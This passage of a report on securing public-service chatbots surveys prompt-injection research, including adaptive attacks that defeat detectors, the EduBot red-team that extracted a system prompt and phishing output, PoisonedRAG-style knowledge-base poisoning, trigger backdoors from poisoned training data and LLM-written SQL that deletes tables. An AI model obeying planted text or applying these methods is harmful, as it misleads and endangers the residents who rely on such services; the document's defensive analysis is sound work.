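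The researchers used four kinds of attacker, all of which proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the most promising attempts. The first used the target model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change. The second was a model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for attacks that came closer to success. The third used an LLM to rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

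The table shows how the LLM-guided search performed against eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with tools for messaging, travel and office work. Seven of the defences were applied to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model with extra training.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success after adapting | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
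|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

The other four defences were tested on different benchmarks. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

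MELON and PIGuard both blocked every fixed injection on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most adaptive attacks got through. Many successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging more legitimate text. PIGuard did make attacks harder, raising the median number of queries needed from 13 to 46. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%, a loss that a public service could hardly accept.

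The choice of model also mattered. With no added defence, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting reduced this to 47% and PIGuard to 49%. However, Nasr and colleagues expected the search to overcome GPT-5 Mini as well if given a larger budget.

People were better attackers than the search software. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the software succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

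These results do not apply directly to a government service. The search attack received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a member of the public would see only a refusal. The researchers also deliberately gave their attackers generous resources, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. But the contestants had no confidence scores and did not know which defence they faced, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The agent tests counted an attack as successful when the assistant carried out the attacker's task, so they are more relevant to the agents that governments are considering than to a chatbot that can only answer.

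### Follow-up tests in 2026

Later studies confirm that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but the size of the advantage varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. With adaptive attacks, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Nasr and colleagues found much larger increases. The studies used different models and attackers, so the defences in the later one may have faced weaker attacks.

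*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that improving a single detector brings diminishing returns, and that several detectors working in different ways would be harder to evade. If two filters each missed 10% of attacks independently, together they would miss only 1%. But filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks, and a second filter then adds little. Nasr and colleagues combined several guardrails and still got attacks through, so an operator can't assume that the errors are independent.

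*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine configurations, making more than 20,000 attacks in total. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that checked the model's output, written in ordinary application code, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

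The attacker in that experiment tried to extract secrets the researchers had embedded in the system, so the code could check for something specific. An operator could use a similar check to keep an access key out of a chatbot's answers. That check would be much less useful against wrong advice about benefits, which has no fixed form.

The filter in *MINE* (2026) is closer to what a guidance chatbot needs, because it protects a model that answers questions from documents. It removes passages that seem irrelevant to the question and keeps the evidence around them. The developers tested it with an attack that relied on full knowledge of how the filter works and placed two on-topic injections at opposite ends of a document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of questions and 23.20% on another. This is a better test than a list of old attacks, but the developers designed the attack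 themselves and did not keep revising it after each failure, so other researchers may well find attacks that succeed more often.

Attack methods are improving too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 16 agents that shared notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents had up to 320 attempts to make a target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

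Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven target models, resisted attack in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts but in only 66% over the full 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in just 1%. This matters to any department that plans to host an open-weight model to keep data in-house.

Gemini 4 Argon's resistance also depended on which model was attacking. Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attacking agents, but failed in 13% of scenarios when Argon itself ran them. A filter that passes a test this year may therefore fail next year, because attackers will have better models.

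Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without Google's external defences, and most of the attackers' goals were harmless. A model that refuses dangerous requests might resist harmful injections more often than harmless ones. In a smaller test with malicious goals and Google's defences switched on, their method still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with only 25 queries per scenario.

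### Injection rates for current models

A published success rate means little without the number of attempts. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than this formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. The difference probably arose because some scenarios were easy to break and others resisted almost every attack. The formula therefore predicts the results of repeated stock attacks poorly, and it doesn't account for an attacker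 who learns from each failure.

Developers now publish how often prompt injections succeed in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful injections in 200 attempts in a coding test but many when the model operated a computer through its screen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July card for Claude Opus 5, which used a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

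OpenAI reports direct and indirect injection separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, far below its rate for indirect ones. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to improve its models (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The model may therefore resist GPT-Red better than it resists other attackers. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports similar results from OpenAI's own tests of the later GPT-6 Sol, with 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect.

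Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker of its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate at which indirect injection succeeded within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
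| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
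| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | Not reported | 2.87% | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind's agent swarm | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% | Kurakin and colleagues |

The two rows for Gemini 4 Argon show how much the result depends on the test. Gray Swan collects attacks from its public contests and tries them on each model, while Google DeepMind's agents kept revising their attacks against Argon itself. The attacks also had different goals, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the whole gap. An operator can reasonably use Gray Swan's figures to choose between models, since 2.3% and 94.3% are so far apart, but those figures don't predict how often a determined attacker would succeed.

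Most of these tests involve agents that read text someone else has planted. A public chatbot must also handle users who persist after a refusal. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). In longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single messages, so a ranking based on one kind of test may not hold for the other. Cisco tested the models without any operator's guardrails, and a chatbot with a narrow subject and a good output check might do better.

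### Tests closer to public services

Few published tests involve public-service chatbots, and none of the three below gives a success rate for a live service.

The security company SentinelOne tested a chatbot that a government office uses to answer residents' questions about education. SentinelOne's *Breaking the Black Box* calls it EduBot and doesn't name the government. The testers had no access to EduBot's code or system prompt, so they could learn about its defences only from its replies.

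EduBot refused direct commands to ignore its instructions, requests disguised as role-play or teaching material, and attempts that switched between Arabic and English. The testers eventually got past its filters by changing the technical form of their requests but not their harmful purpose. EduBot then produced a phishing button with a malicious link and what SentinelOne describes as a nearly word-for-word copy of its system prompt.

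The testers could not compare that copy with the original, and a model can invent plausible instructions. But at least part of the copy was probably genuine, because it included a rule to treat questions about how the chatbot works as though a child had asked them, which matched an oddly childish reply the testers had already received. SentinelOne believes that the input check judged the requests by their apparent purpose and that the output check missed harmful content inside structured text. This is plausible, but SentinelOne inferred it from the chatbot's behaviour.

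EduBot's limited access to data worked better than its filters. When the testers asked for student data, the chatbot replied that it had none, which SentinelOne attributes to a design that confines it to the documents it retrieves. SentinelOne sells protection against such attacks, its account gives no count of attempts, and nobody has independently checked it. The account is good evidence that a deployed public chatbot can pass the usual tests and still fail, but it can't show how common such failures are.

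Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a contest on data leaks in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries attacked simulated applications. The contest had seven challenges, in English and regional languages. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), simple requests extracted protected data from applications with weak security. The same request could fail on one attempt and succeed on another, so a single refusal is weak evidence that an application is secure.

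In one IMDA example, a participant working in English needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract an application's protected data. In Khmer, the first simple question extracted the data from the same application, and IMDA records the time as zero seconds. IMDA suggests that the model may not have linked the Khmer question to the information it was supposed to protect.

This supports the concern that a filter tested in English may be weak in other languages, but it is one example from a preliminary report. IMDA doesn't say which language the participant tried first. Someone who had already spent an hour on the English version would know what to look for, so the real difference between the languages may be smaller than it appears.

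The Korean study has the clearest numbers but the least realistic setting. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 medical scenarios, such as a pregnant woman asking about nausea, and ran each three times per model with an injection and three times without.

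The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 control conversations, which shows that the injection caused nearly all the bad advice. Two turns later, after the simulated patient had asked about safety, the manipulated recommendation was still present in 75 of the 108 injected conversations.

The researchers then tried the most dangerous scenario, recommending thalidomide during pregnancy, on three larger models. The attack worked in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These rates are uncertain because there were so few runs. A model that failed 55% of the time would still fail every run in about one in 20 five-run experiments.

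Lee and colleagues connected directly to the models, without an operator's guardrails or a knowledge base of approved guidance. Their software also altered the patient's message before the model received it, which in real life would require malicious code in the patient's browser or control of another component. An attacker with that much control over the browser could probably change the displayed answer without manipulating the model. The study therefore shows how readily these models accepted false medical evidence in their prompts, but it gives little indication of how often an outsider could insert it.

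It also reports that some of the unsafe recommendations resembled normal medical advice, which makes them hard for output filters to catch. The researchers concluded that operators should concentrate on keeping injected text out of the prompt instead of trying to catch the bad advice afterwards. A judge model checking a benefits chatbot's answer would have the same difficulty with a plausible but false rule.

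### What imperfect filters can still do

Nasr and colleagues don't recommend removing detectors. They describe detectors as limited but useful, because they block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. Most people who attack a public chatbot are probably unsophisticated. Even in a November 2026 contest described in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model, and 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded.

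Filters outside the model can further reduce the success rate of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result depended on added safeguards that examined incoming text and risky actions. Without them, the success rate was 3.70%, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Safeguards were less effective in the screen test of Claude Opus 4.6, where more than half of attacks still succeeded within 200 attempts.

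Safeguards also raise the price of an attack. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, searched for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost above $14,200. Few people would spend thousands of dollars just to embarrass a council through its chatbot. However, the search used publicly documented techniques, so an expert with a new idea might spend much less.

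Filters can also alert staff to an attack in progress. Someone who needs 100 attempts may set off dozens of alerts before one succeeds, which gives staff time to slow the account down or suspend it. An attacker can avoid many of these alerts by renting the same commercial model, practising on it privately and sending only the finished attack. The practice setup won't match the chatbot exactly if the operator keeps its prompts and filters private, but practising still reduces the number of attempts that staff can see.

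Alerts are harder to act on when the attack comes from planted text. An innocent user then triggers the filter, and suspending their account would leave the text in place for the next person. To find the source, staff need a record of which passages the chatbot retrieved for each answer.

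## PoisonedRAG and spam on official websites: poisoning what a chatbot reads

Since 2024, researchers have measured how often false passages planted in a chatbot's knowledge base change its answers. There is less evidence about how an attacker might get such passages into government sources, and most of it comes from spam campaigns.

### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds texts to the knowledge base so that anyone who asks the question gets that answer. The attacker can't read the knowledge base and has no access to the model that writes the answers. In the stricter "black-box" version, the attacker also doesn't know which embedding model the search uses.

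A planted text has to meet two conditions. The search must return it for the chosen question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. The attack success rate is the share of target questions for which both happen:

ASR = (1/M) Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

M is the number of target questions, Qᵢ is one of them, and Rᵢ is its false answer. D is the original knowledge base, and Γ is the set of planted texts. Top-k means the k passages closest to the question. The bracket is 1 if the chatbot gives the false answer and 0 otherwise.

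The two conditions can conflict. On one set of questions, texts that only repeated the question always reached the model but produced the false answer 3% of the time, because they contained no claim for the model to use. Texts that stated the false claim, with no effort to rank well, produced it 69% of the time on the same questions and every time on another set. An on-topic false statement can therefore work without any technical skill. Zou and colleagues wrote each planted text in two parts, one for each condition. A language model drafted the false claim in one to three attempts on average.

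PoisonedRAG tested 100 factual questions from each of three standard collections. It planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. Without an attack, the system answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly. The table gives the black-box results with Google's PaLM 2 model, including a later test on a chatbot built from all of English Wikipedia.

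| Knowledge base | Texts in it | Planted texts per million, for one question | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 1.9 | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 1.0 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 0.6 | 91% |
| Full Wikipedia chatbot | 21,015,324 | 0.2 | 94–100% |

Knowing the embedding model made little difference to the attack, so an operator gains little by keeping the model secret. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions, the black-box texts changed none of the answers. A poisoned chatbot would therefore score as well as before on a general accuracy test.

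### Why the share of the store is the wrong measure

GOV.UK Chat's knowledge base held about 700,000 passages in October 2025. Five planted texts would make up

5 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0007%

of that store. But if the chatbot retrieved five passages for a question and the planted texts ranked highest, they would make up

5 / 5 = 100%

of the guidance the model read.

Adding another 700,000 passages about passports and fishing licences would halve the first figure and leave the second unchanged. Planted passages compete only with others on the same point, and there may be few of those. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked 50 ordinary questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five. Official guidance may contain even fewer competing passages, because good editors try to state each rule once.

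An attacker could plant all five texts by adding one false page in a single break-in, because GOV.UK Chat's software splits an average page into about seven passages.

The share of retrieved passages that are poisoned is a better measure, but it still understates the risk. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, the five planted texts made up about 10% of what the model read, yet the false answer still appeared for 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

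### The first defences

Retrieving more passages was one of four defences tested in the original experiment. It made the attack succeed less often, but each answer took more computation, and an attacker could respond by planting more texts.

In another test, a language model reworded each question before the search so that poisoned texts written for the original wording might no longer rank highly. The attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Operators therefore can't count on the public's varied phrasing for protection.

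The researchers then measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict, as random characters are. The planted texts were fluent, so any threshold that caught most of them also flagged many clean ones. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because each planted text had different wording.

Two more elaborate forms of retrieval, Self-RAG and CRAG, check whether retrieved passages are relevant or useful before relying on them. The attack still succeeded against them between 70% and 87% of the time. Relevance checks were poorly suited to catching the planted texts, which were on topic.

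### How attacks and defences changed in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues reduced the attack to a single text per question. Their method, CorruptRAG, presents the correct answer as outdated, exploiting models' tendency to give more weight to recent information. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 85–97% of the time across four OpenAI models, compared with 52–69% for the black-box version of PoisonedRAG when limited to one text. This is a particular concern for benefits and tax, where rates change every year and the model should use the newer figure.

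Supplying the model with more correct text cut the success rate of single-text PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also asked a language model to detect suspicious texts, which cut the success rate of an attack based on planted instructions to 6%. But the model flagged only 10% of CorruptRAG's planted texts, and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. A prompt injection detector bought by a department may therefore not protect against false facts.

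*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences. The attacks worked well on five standard sets of questions, but significantly less well on expanded versions of them. The headline success rates may therefore be too high for other collections. The more advanced retrieval systems in the benchmark, including ones that hold conversations or act as agents, were still vulnerable.

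The newest and most detailed re-test, *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026), ran PoisonedRAG against a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of two collections. On HotpotQA, the false answer appeared in 17 of 100 replies with no planted text, 60 with one planted text and 96 with five. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did hardly any better, giving the false answer in 57 replies with one planted text and 95 with five.

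They also gave the model each planted passage on its own. In all 96 successful HotpotQA cases with five planted passages, at least one passage was enough by itself to produce the attacker's answer. The same was true in 91 of 92 cases on Natural Questions. The extra passages mainly gave the attacker more chances to succeed and displaced genuine evidence.

The number of copies had a much larger effect on detection. Two of the detectors examined the similarity scores of the retrieved passages, with thresholds set to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, each caught 59 of the 60 false answers when one passage was planted, but none of 96 when five were planted. This is probably because one planted passage stands out from four genuine ones, while five planted passages resemble each other. An operator who tested with only one planted passage would have concluded that the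 detectors were nearly perfect.

TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages, then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. It did better with five planted passages, reducing the number of replies containing the false answer from 96 to 32. With one planted passage, the count stayed at 60, but many of these replies mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it. When a second language model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, the count fell from 35 without TrustRAG to 11 with it.

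The effect on honest users is unclear. The judge could not tell whether 147 of 200 TrustRAG answers to clean HotpotQA questions were correct, compared with 80 of 200 without a defence. This method also poses a problem for government services, which use retrieval to replace what the model learned in training. A model trained on last year's benefit rate might treat this year's correct rate as suspicious.

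Dahal and Xiong also tried telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage, endorsement of the false answer rose when this warning was added, from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. They tested adapted versions of the published defences, so these figures may not match the original systems, but operators shouldn't rely on a warning in the system prompt.

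A subtler attack would plant a passage that produces the false answer only when combined with genuine guidance, so a reviewer reading the passage alone might find nothing wrong with it. This was much harder to achieve, working in only 7 of 311 attempts on the smaller Llama model and in none on the larger one.

All these experiments used models older than those behind current public services. Newer models may be better at noticing contradictions among retrieved passages, but that would not help if every passage gave the same false income limit.

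### Spam on government domains

The experiments start with the planted text already in the knowledge base. An outsider can put it there only if a source that feeds the chatbot accepts text from outsiders, as many official websites do.

Researchers at Citizen Lab found PDFs advertising hacking services on sites belonging to at least six US states and several counties, according to TechRadar's *Criminals publish ads for hacking services on US government websites*. Gizmodo, citing 404 Media, reported PDFs linking to pornography and scams on the sites of a New Jersey town, the New York State Museum and Reginfo.gov, a federal site about regulations. TechRadar's *US government vaccine hub, other sites abused in cyberattack* describes how attackers made a health department domain for vaccine advice display thousands of AI-generated articles. Most covered popular search topics, such as video games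 and restaurants, and contained wrong or incomplete information.

These campaigns seem to have aimed at search engines and web users, not at government chatbots. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, based on evidence gathered up to July 2025, describes the case closest to knowledge-base poisoning, in which scammers put PDFs with fake customer service numbers on university sites and the site of Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. They titled the PDFs as questions a customer might ask and also posted the numbers on public forums. In a separate account, ZeroFox writes that Google's Gemini gave one of the numbers as a company's genuine contact number.

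ZeroFox, which sells protection against such threats, doesn't report how often chatbots repeated the numbers. It believes that AI systems give more weight to .gov and .edu addresses than to others. The case shows that planted text can reach AI answers outside a laboratory, but the number Gemini repeated had appeared in several places, so an official domain may not have been the reason. A fake benefits helpline would be at least as useful to a fraudster as a fake airline one.

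A trusted domain can also get a new owner. TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* reports that ChatGPT cited hacked sites and expired domains with new owners, including former charity addresses that now promote gambling. A chatbot operator who approves a list of domains and never rechecks it could have the same problem.

### Five ways to fill an index

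The risk to a particular chatbot depends on who can add text to its index.

| Source of the index | Who can add text | What an outside attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feed from an editorial system | Authorised editors | An editor's account, or an editor who accepts a false claim |
| Crawl of a whole official domain | Editors and anyone who can place a file on the site | An open upload form or a hijacked section of the site |
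| Uploaded documents | Anyone with permission to upload | An ordinary user account |
| Search of the open web | Anyone who can publish online | A page that ranks well for the question |
| Past conversations | Any user whose exchanges the system reuses | Access to the chat window |

GOV.UK Chat is in the first row, so a PDF in an unguarded upload folder would not enter its index. A council chatbot that relies on a crawl of the council's whole website is much more vulnerable, even though the operators of both chatbots could truthfully say they use only official sources. Council sites often publish residents' planning objections and consultation responses beside the council's own guidance, and a crawler doesn't separate these from statements of policy.

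The main risk with uploaded documents is that one person's upload could affect another person's answer. If the chatbot can read a claimant's letter only in her own case, she can mislead it about herself, which is a fraud problem departments already have. A letter added to a shared index can also distort the answers other people get.

Open web search gives the operator the least control over what a chatbot reads. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) records that DuckDuckGo's AI search falsely reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The entry traces the story to a Reddit group that set out to plant false news for AI systems. The group needed no access to DuckDuckGo's systems to publish the story. The entry is an AI-generated summary and also blames hallucination, so the exact cause is uncertain.

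A system that saves its best answers as examples for later users lets users add text to its sources, even if past conversations never leave the service. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes AgentPoison, an earlier attack that poisoned the long-term memory and knowledge bases of AI agents. The attack had a high success rate with a small proportion of poisoned entries, and the agents otherwise behaved normally. A service can avoid much of this risk by keeping each user's history separate and having staff write the shared examples.

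### Why 250 training documents are a different problem

Training-data poisoning also depends more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the total, but for a different reason. A search picks the planted texts out of a knowledge base, whereas training involves no search and the model has to learn the attacker's behaviour from repeated examples.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned from 250 documents to produce gibberish after the trigger, and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

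This does not show that 250 web pages could change what a model says about childcare support. Nothing else in the training data contradicts an instruction to produce gibberish after a rare phrase. A false income limit would be contradicted by every page that gives the true one, and the model would have to repeat it in answers to many differently worded questions, without a special trigger. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

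Further experiments produced behaviours more useful to an attacker. After a trigger, models switched from English to German or complied with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. The experiment with harmful requests poisoned the later fine-tuning stage, where developers have more control over the data than they do over the public web. Like the gibberish, both behaviours still depended on a trigger. Innocent users are unlikely to use a phrase that only the attacker knows, and people will quickly notice gibberish if the trigger is a common phrase, such as the name of a benefit.

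The backdoors might also not survive until release. Continued training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the researchers didn't test whether backdoors from initial training survive realistic safety training. They say they have not shown a complete attack on a finished model.

Retrieval adds another obstacle, since a chatbot with the current guidance in its prompt has less need to rely on what it learned in training. The knowledge base is a far more direct target for an attacker who wants to change one rule for one department's users, if he can write to it.

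### Controlling what enters the index

The strongest defence is to control who can publish to the sources a chatbot reads, because this works before the search runs and doesn't depend on recognising false content. ZeroFox recommends requiring authentication or checks against bots in the upload areas of official sites. Chatbot operators can also exclude those areas from the index.

Live services give only indirect evidence for this control. The spam cases show what happens on sites with weak controls, and GOV.UK Chat shows that a large service can run on an editorial feed. But its published jailbreak figures don't measure whether an attacker could get a false page through the publishing system.

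Editorial control also leaves the risk of a dishonest insider or a stolen account. Departments can limit the damage by giving each account only the access its task needs, a rule known as least privilege. An editor who maintains pages on fishing licences shouldn't be able to publish a page on childcare. The search could apply the same rule by ranking pages from the department responsible for a subject above stray pages from other publishers.

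As a second check, software can compare the old and new versions of a page and hold any change to an amount, a deadline, a phone number or a link until another editor approves it. This would delay urgent corrections, so a service that values immediate updates might hold only those high-risk changes. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) divides existing defences into those that change the system's architecture, its retrieval or its generation of answers. An editor's approval falls outside all three, and the experiments with PoisonedRAG and its successors don't measure how many false changes a reviewer would catch.

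Operators can also ask the chatbot a fixed list of questions after every update. The list needs a question for each important rule, worded in several ways, because a random sample would probably miss a targeted attack. Zou and colleagues changed the answers they targeted without affecting any of the 1,000 others. The list would also catch errors that no attacker caused, such as GOV.UK Chat's incorrect statement that tax-free childcare has no income limit.

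### Comparing passages

Once a false passage is in the index, software can compare it with the other passages that a search returns. RAGDefender, described in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), filters out passages that seem adversarial. Its lowest reported attack success rate was 4%, in a laboratory test with a Gemini model on MS-MARCO, which is not a typical rate for a live service.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the retrieved passages in a way that puts a mathematical limit on how far planted ones can shift the result. It also requires a minimum level of accuracy, because a chatbot that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. A public service could sensibly include the same accuracy requirement in a contract.

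Comparing retrieved passages works best when several independent ones state the same fact. Government guidance often has only one authoritative page for a rule, and the attacker may have changed that page. Genuine passages can also disagree, for instance when a rate differs between Scotland and England or between two tax years. A filter that removed passages that disagreed with the majority might delete the exception that applied to the user.

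The wording of a passage also doesn't show whether it is true. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that a defence that examines only the surface of the text is relying on something the attacker controls. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats the subject matter of the document store as a security variable, and notes that one filter based on perplexity had limited effect on technical documents. A department should therefore test any such filter on its own guidance, both with a single planted passage and with several.

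### Finding and removing a false passage

If the chatbot still gives a false answer, staff need to know which passages the model read, which version of which page they came from, and who published it. An ordinary database can hold these records. They don't show whether a passage is true, but they let staff find the source by searching the logs instead of inferring it from the answer. *Tracing Target Answers* mentions one system, RAGForensics, designed to trace the source after an incident and help with the clean-up.

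Deleting planted passages works well in the laboratory, provided none are missed. With five planted passages on Natural Questions, Dahal and Xiong found 90 questions for which poisoning had introduced the false answer. When they removed all the planted passages, the false answer disappeared for 87 of the 90. But one passage was nearly always enough to cause the error, so deleting four of the five could leave users with the same wrong answer. Staff who find one false page should therefore check everything else from the same account or upload route.

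They also have to remove the passage from the index, because deleting a web page doesn't necessarily delete the chatbot's copy. An editorial feed can send the deletion automatically, but if the index relies on a crawler, the old text may stay there until the crawler's next visit. The experiments removed passages directly from the model's prompt, so they don't show how quickly or completely a live service would carry out these steps.

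Cleaning the index doesn't correct answers that people have already received. If the service uses earlier turns as context, it can repeat the false income limit when someone asks a follow-up question, so staff may also need to clear the limit from stored conversations. Staff can use the same records to identify who received the answer. A parent who decided not to apply for childcare support won't know the guidance has been corrected unless the department tells her.

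## Chatbots that query a database: the injection experiments and the limits that contain them

Poisoned guidance can make a chatbot give a parent the wrong income limit, but it can't reveal a neighbour's claim. To tell her the status of her own claim, a chatbot needs some access to the database that holds everyone's claims. Developers can write a few fixed lookups for the model to choose from, or let the model write its own database queries. Model-written queries take less programming and can answer questions that nobody planned for. But anyone who manipulates the model can then make the database do whatever the chatbot's account allows.

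### How a model comes to write SQL

Developers often connect a model to a database through a framework, ready-made software that passes text between the two. LangChain, a popular framework, answers a simple question in three steps. First, it sends the model the user's question with a description of the database's tables, and the model writes an SQL query. LangChain then runs the query and adds the results to the prompt. Finally, the model uses the results to answer in ordinary language. LangChain also offers an agent version that can run several queries for one question.

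An attacker can manipulate the model through a question, or by planting text in the database that the model later reads in query results. The usual tools for detecting SQL injection don't help much, because they look for user text that has altered a programmer's command. Here the model writes the whole command, so a harmful query can be ordinary SQL. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need to know SQL, because the model translates plain-language requests into SQL.

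### The experiments on a job site

For *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Castro and colleagues built a small job site with a chatbot and a database of users' contact details and job adverts. The chatbot's database account could read, change or delete anything in it, so the model was the only safeguard. They ran each attack 30 times against OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

| Attack | Rule in the prompt | Success, one query per question | Success, several queries |
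|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | None | 100% | 100% |
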